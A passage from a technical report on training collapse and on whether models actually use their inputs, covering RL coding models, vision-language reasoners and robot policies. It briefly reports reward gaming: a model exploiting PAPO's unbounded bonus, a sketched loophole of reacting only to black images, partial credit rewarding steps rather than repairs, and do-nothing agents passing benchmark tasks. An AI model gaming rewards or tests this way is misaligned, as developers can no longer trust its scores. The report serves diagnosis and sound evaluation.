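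The smooth outputs address a closed gate inside the network. The original output function, ReLU, returns zero for every negative input, so its derivative there is also zero. Its replacement, softplus, levels off gradually and always has some slope. Switching to softplus rescued most REINFORCE runs. Six actor-critic runs remained below the standard, but they had made little progress and had not collapsed. In longer runs at a higher learning rate, however, all three actor-critic learners with smooth outputs improved and then collapsed.

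The baseline made no difference to the unmodified method. It can help while the learner still wins some auctions, because a zero return then counts as worse than expected and makes the losing bid less likely. With smooth outputs and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the reward dropped repeatedly without a baseline and was much steadier with one. Once the learner loses every auction, all bids have the same return, so subtracting the baseline pushes equally against every bid and the pushes cancel out on average.

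Combining capped updates with smooth outputs prevented collapse in all the REINFORCE runs, but five of nine actor-critic runs still collapsed. To look for a cause, Kumar and colleagues examined the critic of an actor-critic learner with neither change, close to its collapse. In a state with two auctions left, a bid just above 5 was worth about 15, and a losing bid about 10, because the learner could still win the last auction. The critic valued the winning bid at about −5 and the losing bid at about 0. Its estimates included the payment of 5 but almost none of the value of the rest of the episode, so it ranked losing above winning. Capping the updates can't correct this error, since smaller steps in the wrong direction still lead to losing bids. The diagnosis rests on one rerun of one seed, so other collapses may have had other causes.

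### A coding model that almost stopped writing

Language models can lose their training signal in a similar way. GRPO and related algorithms compare a group of attempts at the same task. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEGO-RL* that a group contributes no gradient if its attempts all earn the same reward. For a coding model that earns 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 otherwise, this happens whenever all attempts fail or all succeed. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail 66% of the time. At a success rate of 64%, all eight get the same reward only about 3% of the time.

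The success rate at the start may therefore determine whether such training works. Du and colleagues started from a model that already solved 64.0% of the problems in a standard test of repairing real software, and training raised this to 70.4%. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that started out much weaker. It had to fix bugs in entire software projects, learning from about 280 tasks with a pass-or-fail reward, and almost all its attempts failed.

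Within 30 training steps, the entropy of the model's output, which measures how much its choice of the next token varies, fell from 0.42 to 0.03. If the unit is nats, this is equivalent to going from about 1.5 equally likely options per token to barely more than one. The outputs shrank to about four tokens, far too few to repair anything. The program kept running without an error, and the loss kept changing.

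Verma suggests that the model settled on a short, safe answer because it couldn't reach a correct one. The reward alone doesn't explain this, since a four-token answer and a long failed attempt both earn zero. Groups in which every attempt failed produce no gradient, so the shift toward short answers must have come from the few groups with unequal rewards. Verma also blames the algorithm's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, which makes it hard for rare tokens to become common. Once all the answers were short and nearly identical, the rewards no longer contained any information that could have reversed the shift.

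The second run switched to a different limit, Clip-Cov, meant to keep the model exploring, and added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Entropy then held at about 0.28. Verma made both changes at once, so the run doesn't show which mattered. Later runs added partial credit for steps such as running commands and producing edits, which gave the attempts in a group different rewards. By the sixth version, training was stable for 146 steps, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the average reward was flat. The partial credit had rewarded those steps rather than repairs. Verma concludes that the model solved too few of these tasks for pass-or-fail rewards to teach it more.

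A model can also enter reinforcement learning with too little variety in its answers. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle that leads from low entropy to "gradient death". Extending the earlier training on example answers from 1 to 5.8 epochs lowered the model's entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. But entropy before reinforcement learning did not reliably predict performance after it. With one seed, the model trained for 3.8 epochs started with higher entropy than those trained for 1.9 or 2.9 epochs, yet did worse after reinforcement learning.

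Low entropy can also be harmless. Verma stopped a run on mathematics problems at around step 50 because its entropy was low, then resumed it, and its score on held-out problems rose from 0.586 to 0.653. Verma now treats low entropy on its own as a warning, and stops a run for it only if the rewards within groups also hardly differ and held-out results have stopped improving.

### Restarting from an open mask

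The earlier comparison of training losses, which separates a stuck run from a bad objective, needs a second run that starts from an open mask. Both runs must use the same objective and data, and the score must include any penalty for keeping inputs. In the earlier example, the label depends on five inputs. If the penalty is 0.1 per input, a restarted run could beat the closed mask, which would prove that the first run was stuck. If the penalty is 0.2, a restarted run could not beat the closed mask, and the objective would have to change.

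The predictor must be reinitialized too. In the two-sentence example, opening the mask while keeping the old predictor would lower the payoff from −2 to −10, and the mask would soon close again. Training the new predictor with the mask held open for a while avoids this. The mask shouldn't start too close to 1, because the factor m(1 − m) is as small at 0.99 as at 0.01. A mask that starts there could stay open only because it barely moves, so the designer should compare the scores rather than the masks.

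On the beer reviews, the standard method reached 83.8% accuracy on the palate task from an ordinary start and 75.6% after 20 epochs on first sentences, with the same objective in both cases. These are test accuracies rather than training losses, but the gap strongly suggests that the second system was stuck.

A failed restart doesn't prove that the objective is bad. From the network's default starting values, 17 of 18 unmodified REINFORCE bidders never earned anything. Starting with bids around 10 let them reach rewards, but none of the 18 ended with a high reward until Kumar and colleagues also changed the updates or the outputs. The best score during a run is therefore worth recording along with the last. Several actor-critic bidders had earned at least 5 before they fell to nearly zero, so the policy they lost scored higher on the objective than the one they ended with.

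The evidence is less clear for the coding model. Verma's later runs added penalties and partial credit, so their rewards aren't comparable to the first run's. The share of attempts that pass a test is a fairer measure. It was about 5% in the final version, which is little evidence that a much better policy was achievable.

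## Multimodal models that ignore the image or the instruction

Many current AI systems receive two kinds of input, such as a picture and a question, or a camera image and an instruction. If one input is usually enough to produce the right output, the system may learn to ignore the other, much as a meta-learner that has memorized its tasks ignores its support set. Most of these systems have no explicit mask to inspect, so researchers remove or change one input and check whether the output changes.

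### Picture questions answered without the picture

Models that reason about pictures are often trained partly with reinforcement learning, in which a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The reward is the same whether the model read a length off a diagram or guessed it from the wording of the question.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, tested how much such models rely on the pictures. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on questions with pictures, once with GRPO and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They removed the pictures only for the test, either replacing each one with a plain black or white image or giving the model only the text. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six sets of mostly mathematical questions.

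| Model | With pictures | Blank image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 43.0 | – | – |
| Trained with GRPO | 62.0 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| Trained with DAPO | 55.8 | 55.4 | 56.3 |

Without an image, the DAPO model scored half a point higher than with the right one, and the GRPO model kept 94% of its accuracy. On MathVista, one of the six sets, the DAPO model's accuracy rose from 61.9% with the right images to 62.5% with text alone and 65.4% with blank images. Gao and colleagues conclude that rewarding only final answers turns these models into "blind reasoners".

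Some of the published answers show how a model can be right for the wrong reasons. In a geometry question, the text-only model calculated an angle of 75 degrees but then chose the correct option, 105 degrees. In a question about a bar chart, it listed the same six bar heights as the model that was given the chart. Gao and colleagues call these numbers hallucinated, but six guesses are very unlikely to all match. The chart may have been in the model's earlier training data. The researchers also shortened the published text with another language model, which may have made it inaccurate.

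The scores don't establish that reinforcement learning caused the model to ignore pictures, because there is no score without pictures for the model before this training. Hiding parts of the pictures lowered that earlier model's score by 15.4 points, which suggests that it used them, but a partly hidden picture may mislead a model more than a missing one. Some questions also don't need their picture. For example, textbook chemistry is enough to identify the wrong statement about producing ammonia in one of them. Training a model without pictures from the start would show how high a score the text alone allows.

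The DAPO result needs extra caution. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DAPO model of the same size that collapsed late in training. Its scores match those of Gao and colleagues to the first decimal place on five of the six sets. Gao and colleagues say they retrained their baselines, but if their DAPO model also collapsed, it may have had little visual skill left to lose. The GRPO model is better evidence, and it got only slightly worse without pictures.

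### A reward for depending on the picture

Wang and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and traced 67% of them to misreading the picture, for example by assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle. Their remedy, perception-aware policy optimization (PAPO), adds a reward for answers that depend on the picture.

In each training step, the model first writes several answers to a question with the full picture, and each answer earns 1 or 0 as usual. The program then hides a random 60% of the picture's patches and calculates how probable the same words would have been with the masked picture. Let r be a word's probability with the full picture divided by its probability with the masked one. PAPO adds

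γ(r − ln r − 1)

to the objective, where γ is a small weight. If a word has a probability of 0.6 either way, r is 1 and the term in brackets is zero. If masking lowers the probability to 0.3, the term is 0.31, and if masking lowers it to 0.06, the term is 6.7. The model therefore gains when its words become much less likely without the picture. This requires no extra labels and no second model to judge the answers.

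PAPO raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 47.9% to 49.9%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 58.8% to 61.7%. On the four test sets that depend most on the pictures, the larger model gained an average of 5.3 points. Most of that gain came from a counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The average gain on the other three was 1.7 points.

The added term has no upper limit and does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a model can exploit it. With γ = 0.02 the smaller model improved, but with γ = 0.04 it collapsed and its accuracy fell to 34.4%. The larger model already collapsed at 0.02 when nothing else restrained it, and its reasoning filled with words unrelated to the question. Wang and colleagues also found that hiding the whole picture led to faster collapse than hiding part of it.

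Information theory suggests why. The term in PAPO estimates a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure used in meta-regularization. For a given question, let p be the model's distribution over answers with a particular picture, p̄ the average of p over all pictures, and b its distribution when it sees a black image. Then

average KL(p‖b) = I(answer; picture | question) + KL(p̄‖b).

PAPO is supposed to raise the mutual information on the right, but the model can also raise KL(p̄‖b) by changing only how it responds to black images. Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives option A a probability of 97% for every real picture and option B 97% for a black image, with 1% for each remaining option. The average divergence is 4.4 nats, although the picture has no influence on the answer. A model that used the picture perfectly could get at most ln 4, or 1.4 nats, of information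 from it. With a 60% mask, the equation no longer holds exactly because the visible patches still differ between pictures, but a model can also learn to recognize the hidden patches and react to those.

The ordinary reward discourages this behavior when the right answer depends on the picture, since always choosing A would often be wrong, but not when the text already gives the answer.

Wang and colleagues noticed that the entropy of the model's predictions rose during a collapse, with both the full picture and the masked one. In the coding model that almost stopped writing, entropy fell instead. They therefore subtracted both entropies from the objective, each with its own weight, to penalize the model for spreading its predictions over many unrelated words. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this prevented the collapse and gave the 61.7% reported above. Penalizing only the full-picture entropy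 gave 61.1%, and a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model gave 60.4%. Penalizing only the masked-picture entropy delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

The entropy terms don't remove the loophole in the four-option example, because that model is confident with either image (its entropy is only 0.17 nats). Training also failed at γ = 0.04 even with these terms, so the size of γ still matters.

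A model trained to react to pictures might also react to irrelevant ones. To check this, Wang and colleagues added images of random noise to text-only questions from a general knowledge test. The models trained with PAPO did about as well as those trained without it, or better.

### Sensitive to masking, stable under noise

Gao and colleagues build this second requirement into training. Their method, differential visual reasoning policy (DVRP), compares the model's predictions for the full picture with those for two altered copies. One copy has random patches hidden. The other is

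√(1 − β) · picture + √β · noise,

where β controls the strength of the noise and shrinks as training proceeds. The noise blurs the picture but leaves its content recognizable. The method maximizes

reward + 0.01 · KL(full‖masked) − 0.01 · KL(full‖noisy) − 0.05 · (entropy with masked + entropy with noisy).

The sensitivity term rewards a model when hiding patches changes its predictions, and the stability term penalizes it when noise changes them. On its own, the stability term has the same weakness as the distractor penalty in *Back to the Question*, because a model can avoid the penalty by ignoring the picture. Adding the sensitivity term rewards using the picture well, which makes the divergence from hiding patches large and the divergence from noise small. Ignoring the picture leaves both at zero. Gao and colleagues point to another degenerate solution, in which the model gives every word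 the same probability, and the entropy penalty discourages this.

Average accuracy across the six mathematical sets and four medical ones was 65.4% with GRPO alone, 67.0% with only the stability term added, 68.1% with only the sensitivity term added, and 69.7% with the full method. PAPO scored 67.2%. The stability term helped even without the sensitivity term, so the reward for correct answers seems to have kept that model from ignoring the images.

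The best amount of masking depended on the subject. Results on mathematical questions were best with 60% of the picture hidden. For medical images, accuracy was 74.3% with 20% hidden and 71.4% with 60% hidden. Gao and colleagues suggest that heavy masking destroys small details such as lesions. The gains are consistent with better use of the pictures, but the blind tests cover only the GRPO and DAPO models, so the tests don't show whether DVRP made the model more dependent on the pictures.

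### The price of not reading an instruction

Robots can have the reverse problem and follow the image while ignoring the instruction. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs movements. It usually learns by imitating recorded demonstrations. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that each demonstration pairs many frames and movements with a single instruction, so the data contain far more variety in images than in language. They show that a model trained on such data loses little by ignoring the instruction.

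Let a be the action, v the image and ℓ the instruction. The lowest possible cross-entropy is H(a | v, ℓ) for a policy that reads both inputs and H(a | v) for one that sees only the image. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | v). Mutual information is symmetric, so it can also be written with the instruction first:

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a).

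Entropies of instructions can't be negative, so the right-hand side is at most H(ℓ | v). Therefore

H(a | v) ≤ H(a | v, ℓ) + H(ℓ | v).

A policy that never reads the instruction loses at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known.

Suppose a certain kitchen scene comes with "open the drawer" in 99% of the recordings and "pick up the cup" in 1%. The remaining uncertainty is

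−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056 nats.

If each instruction comes with half of the recordings, the limit on the loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The loss reaches this limit when the two instructions require completely different movements. It is smaller if both movements begin with the same reach forward.

With the 99% split, a policy that ignores the instruction gives the cup movement a probability of only 1%, so a user who asks for the cup will almost always see the drawer open. This failure has little effect on the average loss. The policy's loss on the cup recordings is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but they are so rare that they add only 0.046 nats to the average.

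Even balanced instructions may provide a weak signal, because many frames reveal the task by themselves. Suppose both instructions are equally common, but after the first 10 of 200 frames the arm is clearly heading for one of the objects. Ignoring the instruction then raises the average loss per frame by at most 0.693 × 10/200, or about 0.035 nats.

Xu and colleagues argue that a policy that ignores language is simpler and only slightly worse, though the bound doesn't prove that training will end with such a policy. If they are right, this would be an example of the case described at the start of this report in which the closed mask is easier to learn.

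### Robots given an unexpected instruction

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three robot policies on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. They first removed the instructions. Then they kept the familiar scenes but asked for a different task that was possible there, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column shows how often the robot completed the training task instead of the new one.

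| Policy | Usual instruction | No instruction | No instruction, same scene for all tasks | New instruction | Old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 3.4 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 10.2 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The results without instructions fit the bound. In most of LIBERO, the scene reveals the task, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in more than two thirds of attempts without an instruction. One part of LIBERO uses the same scene for ten different tasks, so the image leaves up to ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of uncertainty about the instruction. Success there drops to 10%, the rate a robot would get by performing the same task every time.

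The π0 policy's poor performance without instructions doesn't show that it follows the instructions it is given, because an empty instruction is unfamiliar input and may itself disrupt the policy. When Fang and colleagues gave π0 a new instruction, it still completed the old task in 45.0% of attempts.

Policies sometimes fail at new instructions because they lack the skill to do the task, rather than because they don't follow the language. The π0.5 policy touched the right object in 30.8% of attempts but finished the task in only 13.2%. To separate the two causes, Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the old task and left the new instruction unchanged. Average success across the three policies rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, which shows that the old object had been distracting them from tasks they could perform.

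Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, set up a case in which the bound is zero. They trained policies on two tasks and always filmed each from its own camera position. The viewpoint therefore identified the task exactly, and reading the instruction could not lower the training loss. When they swapped the viewpoints in the test, the π0 policy followed the viewpoint in 99% of attempts and never completed the instructed task. A smaller policy, SmolVLA, trained on the same data, never followed the viewpoint but completed only 10% of the tasks. Replacing the pretrained vision-language model inside SmolVLA made it more likely to follow the viewpoint.

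The network's design and earlier training must have caused this difference by making one solution easier to learn, since both have the same lowest possible loss under the objective. SmolVLA's low score also shows why a test should count how often the robot follows the wrong cue as well as how often it succeeds. If only successes are counted, a robot that misses every object looks the same as one that confidently performs the wrong task.

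### Making the instruction count

Ignoring the instruction hurts a model's predictions more when the demonstrations are more varied. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 for a real robot arm with 20 demonstrations of one task in a scene and 0, 1 or 2 demonstrations of each of two other tasks. If the opening image doesn't reveal which task is coming, the uncertainty about the instruction is 0, 0.37 or 0.57 nats, respectively. On four of the rarer tasks, the robot succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 of 40 attempts, respectively. Two demonstrations per task made a large difference, although the number of attempts was small and the extra demonstrations also taught the robot the movements.

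Fang and colleagues also propose a method that changes what the robot does after training. Counterfactual action guidance computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

action = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀),

where a₀ is the action without the instruction, a₁ the action with it, and ω is larger than 1. Suppose a policy would move the gripper 4 cm to the left without an instruction, and 1 cm to the left when asked for the cup on the right. The instruction shifts the movement by 3 cm. With ω = 3, the gripper moves 5 cm to the right.

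The method worked best when a separately trained policy that never sees instructions supplied a₀. For π0.5, success with new instructions rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the robot touched the right object in 46.3% of attempts, up from 30.8%. In the real-robot test, guidance raised successes to 8, 20 and 30 of 40 attempts. But the method can only amplify a model's existing reaction to instructions, so OpenVLA-OFT, which hardly reacts to new ones, improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

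Image generators use similar guidance, and developers usually prepare them for it by hiding the text in some training examples. When Fang and colleagues did this with π0.5, success on one group of new instructions fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with guidance. Each example without an instruction trains the policy to act on the image alone, which is the behavior the method is meant to correct.

Gerigk and colleagues use a method called task scrubbing to make it harder for a network to learn to identify the task from the image. The method adds a classifier that learns to identify the task from the network's visual features, and trains the visual part of the network to make that classifier fail. The features still contain information about the task, since a new classifier trained afterwards can identify it. But the features that reveal the task keep changing during training, so the instruction,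 which stays the same, is easier to learn from.

With swapped viewpoints, task scrubbing raised π0's success from 0% to 48% and ended its reliance on the viewpoint. It raised SmolVLA's success from 10% to 73%. For π0.5, two of three training runs improved, but the third still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time, and average success with the familiar viewpoints fell from 66% to 45%. On a real robot, one SmolVLA variant had always followed the color of a cup and a towel in the background. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction in all 40 attempts.

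These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the scrubbing term based on success on the swapped combinations. A developer who doesn't know the misleading cue couldn't do that. The method also needs task labels, and the experiments cover only pairs of tasks.

Gerigk and colleagues tried a more direct approach, penalizing attention to the image. By their measure, language then had more than 90% of the influence on the network's action features, yet π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of attempts and π0.5 in 79%. Much as with a soft mask, a small amount of attention to an input can still pass on enough information to determine the action.

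In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu and colleagues first train a policy that sees only images and learns which movements are possible in a scene. They then freeze it and train additional layers that read the instruction and select or adjust the movements. The frozen policy already does everything that images alone allow, so any further improvement has to come from language. That improvement is still at most H(ℓ | v), and they warn that the added layers will also fall back on the image unless the instructions are varied.

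*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to larger systems, in which a pretrained vision-language model passes its features to a separate network that generates the movements. That network normally starts from random values. APT first trains it on images and movements without instructions, so in effect it starts from the trivial solution. APT then adds layers for language and trains the whole movement network together, instead of freezing the part it trained first.

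They tested the policies on LIBERO-PRO, which changes LIBERO in two ways. One version swaps the positions of objects and keeps the instruction. The other keeps the scene and changes the instruction to name a different object. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four groups of tasks.

| Policy | Objects moved | Different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 |
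| LangForce | 7 | 21 |
| APT | 20 | 18 |
| APT, vision-language model also trained | 27 | 28 |

LangForce, a method that rewards mutual information between actions and instructions, follows new requests far better than π0.5 but does worse when objects move. The 2026 team suggests that forcing a policy to depend on language can weaken its use of the image. APT does reasonably well on both versions, though even its best variant fails almost three quarters of the time.

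An ablation on another simulated benchmark supports the explanation that the starting point matters. The APT policy placed unfamiliar objects correctly in 84% of attempts with the language-free stage and 56% without it. On a real robot with unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings, APT succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts and π0.5 in 16.

### Right answers without the right evidence

Language models with long prompts often have the opposite problem, in that irrelevant text influences their answers. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distractors to questions from 11 existing tests. The distractors were random documents, unrelated chats, or "hard negatives", which resembled the question but did not help to answer it. The average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with hard negatives.

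The largest reported drop is 80.6%, for a model with 8 billion parameters. It is this large because the scores are combined with a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores, and one of the model's scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the drop is about 45%.

A model could safely ignore all the text around the question on some of these tests but not on others. A competition mathematics problem contains everything the model needs, and Gemini's score on such problems fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 with hard negatives. On a test where the answer has to come from several supplied documents, masking out the context would also remove the evidence. Gemini's score on that test fell from 84.0 to 33.0.

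Lee and colleagues then trained smaller models on questions with distractors. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't directly train a model to use the right evidence, because the reward is the same whether the answer came from a relevant document, from memory or by chance from a distractor. The researchers therefore added a second reward for identifying the helpful information in the context. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

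| Distractor | Before training | Reward for the answer | Rewards for answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 35.7 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| Unrelated chat | 34.8 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Hard negatives | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |

Lee and colleagues report a score of 55.5 for random documents, but the harmonic mean of the 11 individual scores is 44.7. With the evidence reward, the models also filtered out distractors more often in the reasoning they wrote before answering. For Qwen3-4B, most of the gain with hard negatives came from the ordinary reward, and the evidence reward added 1.9 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model with unrelated chats, the ordinary reward alone lowered the score from 23.0 to 21.6, while both rewards together raised it to 26.5.

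Rewarding a model for using the right evidence requires knowing which evidence is right. Lee and colleagues knew which text was helpful because they built their training examples from questions, hints and distractors. The recitation term in *RECKONING* needs similar labels. PAPO doesn't need them, but it also rewards responses to the picture that don't help with the question. Even with labels, a model can identify the right passage and still answer from memory. Changing a fact in that passage and checking whether the answer changes with it would reveal this.

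## Tests that show whether the relevant input is used

In a hypothetical picture-sorting task, each episode's support set shows a few examples of an animal, and a masker decides which of ten new pictures to keep. One of them shows that animal, and the other nine are distractors. Over 1,000 test episodes, the masker makes the right decision on 90% of the 10,000 pictures. But it keeps only 2% of the relevant ones, and none of its decisions change when the developer shuffles the support sets so that each episode gets another episode's examples.

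Accuracy alone would not have revealed the fault. The tests that need the least computation come first. Scoring trivial solutions requires no training, and tracking coverage adds little computation to a training run. Some tests of the finished model require training another model.

### Before training

The developer should first calculate the objective's score for a mask that removes everything, a mask that keeps items at random and, if the system gives answers, a constant answer. In the example, the mask that removes everything is right on the 9,000 distractors and scores 90%. The trained masker keeps 20 relevant pictures and 20 distractors, so it is right on 20 + 8,980 = 9,000 pictures and also scores 90%. A mask that keeps 40 pictures at random scores 89.7%.

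Comparing the trivial solutions with a partly trained mask is more useful than comparing them with a perfect one, because training has to pass through a partly trained stage. A perfect mask would score 100%, so the objective may look sound even when it isn't. The half-trained mask described earlier scored lower than the closed one. If a trivial solution scores about as well as a partly trained mask, or better, the objective is at fault. The comparison has to include every penalty in the training loss.

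A constant answer can score well because of an unintended bias in the data. The people who wrote the questions for an early dataset about photographs were looking at the pictures, so they mostly asked about things that were there. Goyal, Khot and colleagues found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) that answering "yes" to every question that began with "Do you see a" scored 87%.

For agents that carry out tasks, the equivalent of a closed mask is doing nothing. In τ-bench, agents handle customer requests and get credit if the database ends up in the right state. Sometimes the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged, for instance when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.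 *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later counted 5 such tasks among 115 in retail. *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer benchmark, reports that its do-nothing agent passed none of 397 tasks.

A score of zero rules out only that one policy. Some τ-bench tasks also require a short string such as "4", and an agent can pass them by returning all the data it has. We also can't tell from a closed mask's score whether training will get stuck or whether the mask will learn a private code, such as a comma that stands for a class.

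### During training

Coverage is most informative when the developer logs it separately for relevant items and distractors. The masker's total coverage of 0.4% is far below the 10% of a perfect mask. But a mask that keeps a random tenth of the pictures also has 10% coverage, even though it loses 90% of the relevant ones.

The masker keeps 2% of relevant pictures and 0.2% of distractors, so it has learned something about relevance, but it discards nearly everything it should keep. A warning sign during training is a score that rises while the share of relevant items kept falls.

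These tests require knowing which items are relevant. If the data has no labels, the developer can label a sample by hand or insert known relevant and irrelevant items. The sample must be large enough to measure low coverage, since 2% of 50 relevant items is only one item.

If the mask assigns weights instead of making yes-or-no decisions, coverage depends on where the developer draws the line. The effective number of examples needs no such line. With weights wᵢ rescaled to sum to one, it is

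1 / Σ wᵢ².

For 100 equal weights, each weight is 0.01 and its square is 0.0001. The squares add up to 0.01, so the effective number is 1/0.01 = 100. If one example has a weight of 0.9 and the other 99 share the remaining 0.1 equally, the squares add up to about 0.8101 and the effective number is about 1.2. The model then learns almost entirely from one example, even though all 100 have some weight.

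The formula comes from importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution and reweights them to represent another. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives an extreme case in which only about 3 of 10 million samples have any weight. In a learned data filter, if the formula's value falls towards 1, this indicates the kind of sparse selection that Ivanova and Ablin found.

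But the effective number can't detect a mask whose values all shrink equally. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that it always lies between 1 and the number of samples, and reaches the maximum whenever all weights are equal. If every mask value shrinks to 0.001, the rescaled weights are equal and 10,000 pictures still count as 10,000. If every value is exactly zero, the formula is undefined. The developer should therefore also log the total weight before rescaling. The formula also ignores the samples' content, so 100 copies of one picture count as 100 examples.

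### Removing the input

After training, the developer can change the relevant input and measure how much the output changes. The developer can remove the input or replace it with something blank, shuffle the inputs among the test examples, or swap one input for another valid one, ideally one that calls for a different answer.

Removing the input works well as a test if the model can normally run without it. A MAML model can, so its accuracy before the update shows how well it performs without a support set. Most models never run without the input during training, and a blank input is unlike anything in their training data.

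In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in photographs and ran a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the altered photographs. It began to predict "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least important squares first, and once a quarter of the image was missing, the predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture. A developer who saw only the changed predictions might conclude that the missing squares had been important.

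Removal can also make an input look less important than it is. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) shows that the shape of the blank area can reveal the class. A black patch with the exact outline of a dog hides the fur but not the silhouette, so the classifier may still predict "dog".

Jain and colleagues found that retraining the classifier on images with half the squares missing made its predictions much more stable. However, Balasubramanian and Feizi object that the retrained model is no longer the one under test. Vision transformers offer a simpler solution because they process an image as a set of patches, so the developer can leave some out entirely. Balasubramanian and Feizi did something similar for older networks by applying the mask at every layer. A ResNet-50 then kept more than 70% accuracy with up to half of each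 image removed.

Language models may decline to answer when a picture is missing. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures from MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions. For one model, gpt-5-nano, the share of replies without a readable answer rose from 10.3% to 67.5%. Its accuracy without pictures therefore depends heavily on how often it guesses.

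The wording of the prompt affects the score too. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the image was removed without comment. When the prompt didn't mention the missing image, models often described one that didn't exist. Developers who want to know how well a model can answer from the text alone should try both prompts and report the higher score.

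### Swapping in another valid input

A swap avoids most of these problems because the model still receives an ordinary picture or text, only the wrong one. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a standard test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. In one of their tasks, text inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They take the examples the model does not label neutral, replace each premise with one from another example chosen at random, and count how often the answer changes. For instance, "The other men were shuffled around" follows from a sentence about men shuffling, but not from "The dog barked".

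The model T5-large was 89.3% accurate on the MNLI data set but changed its answer in only 71.5% of the swaps. Adding swapped pairs labeled "neutral" to its training data raised this share to 99.7% and left its accuracy unchanged. Adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy on the same task but lowered its share of changed answers from 92.9% to 62.0%.

The evidence is strongest when removing the input and swapping it give the same result. *NepOOC-M* (2026) tested a model that detects misleading picture captions in Nepali and English. Replacing the pictures with black ones or with pictures from other examples changed at most 1 of 228 predictions. The part of the network that processes images had received a gradient during training, so a gradient does not prove that a model uses an input.

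Swaps can also mislead. A model that only counts the words shared by two texts would pass the test by Elazar and colleagues, because random pairs share few words. The researchers also had to drop a data set based on photo captions, because only 70% of the random pairs they checked were neutral. Many captions mention a man or a woman, so random pairs often seemed to describe the same person.

A model may also recognize a substitute without comparing it with the rest of the input. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined datasets of picture questions that include deliberately unanswerable ones. In one dataset, the unanswerable questions had random pictures from other sources. A simple classifier given only the pictures could tell these questions from the answerable ones with a score of 84%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. In another dataset, whose makers had masked parts of the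 pictures, the score was 100%. Substitutes should therefore come from the same source as the originals.

The test after a swap should count changed decisions rather than measure accuracy. Suppose the masker's new support sets show animals that appear in none of the ten pictures. A perfect masker would now remove every picture, and its accuracy against the original labels would fall to 90%, the same as the faulty masker's. But the perfect masker would have changed 1,000 decisions, and the faulty one none. A stricter test uses examples of an animal that appears in one of the nine distractors, so that a working masker has to drop the picture it kept before and keep a different one.

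### Training a blind baseline

A blind baseline tests the data rather than a particular model. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe choosing which part of the input to keep, deleting the rest from the training and test examples, then training a new model from scratch and testing it.

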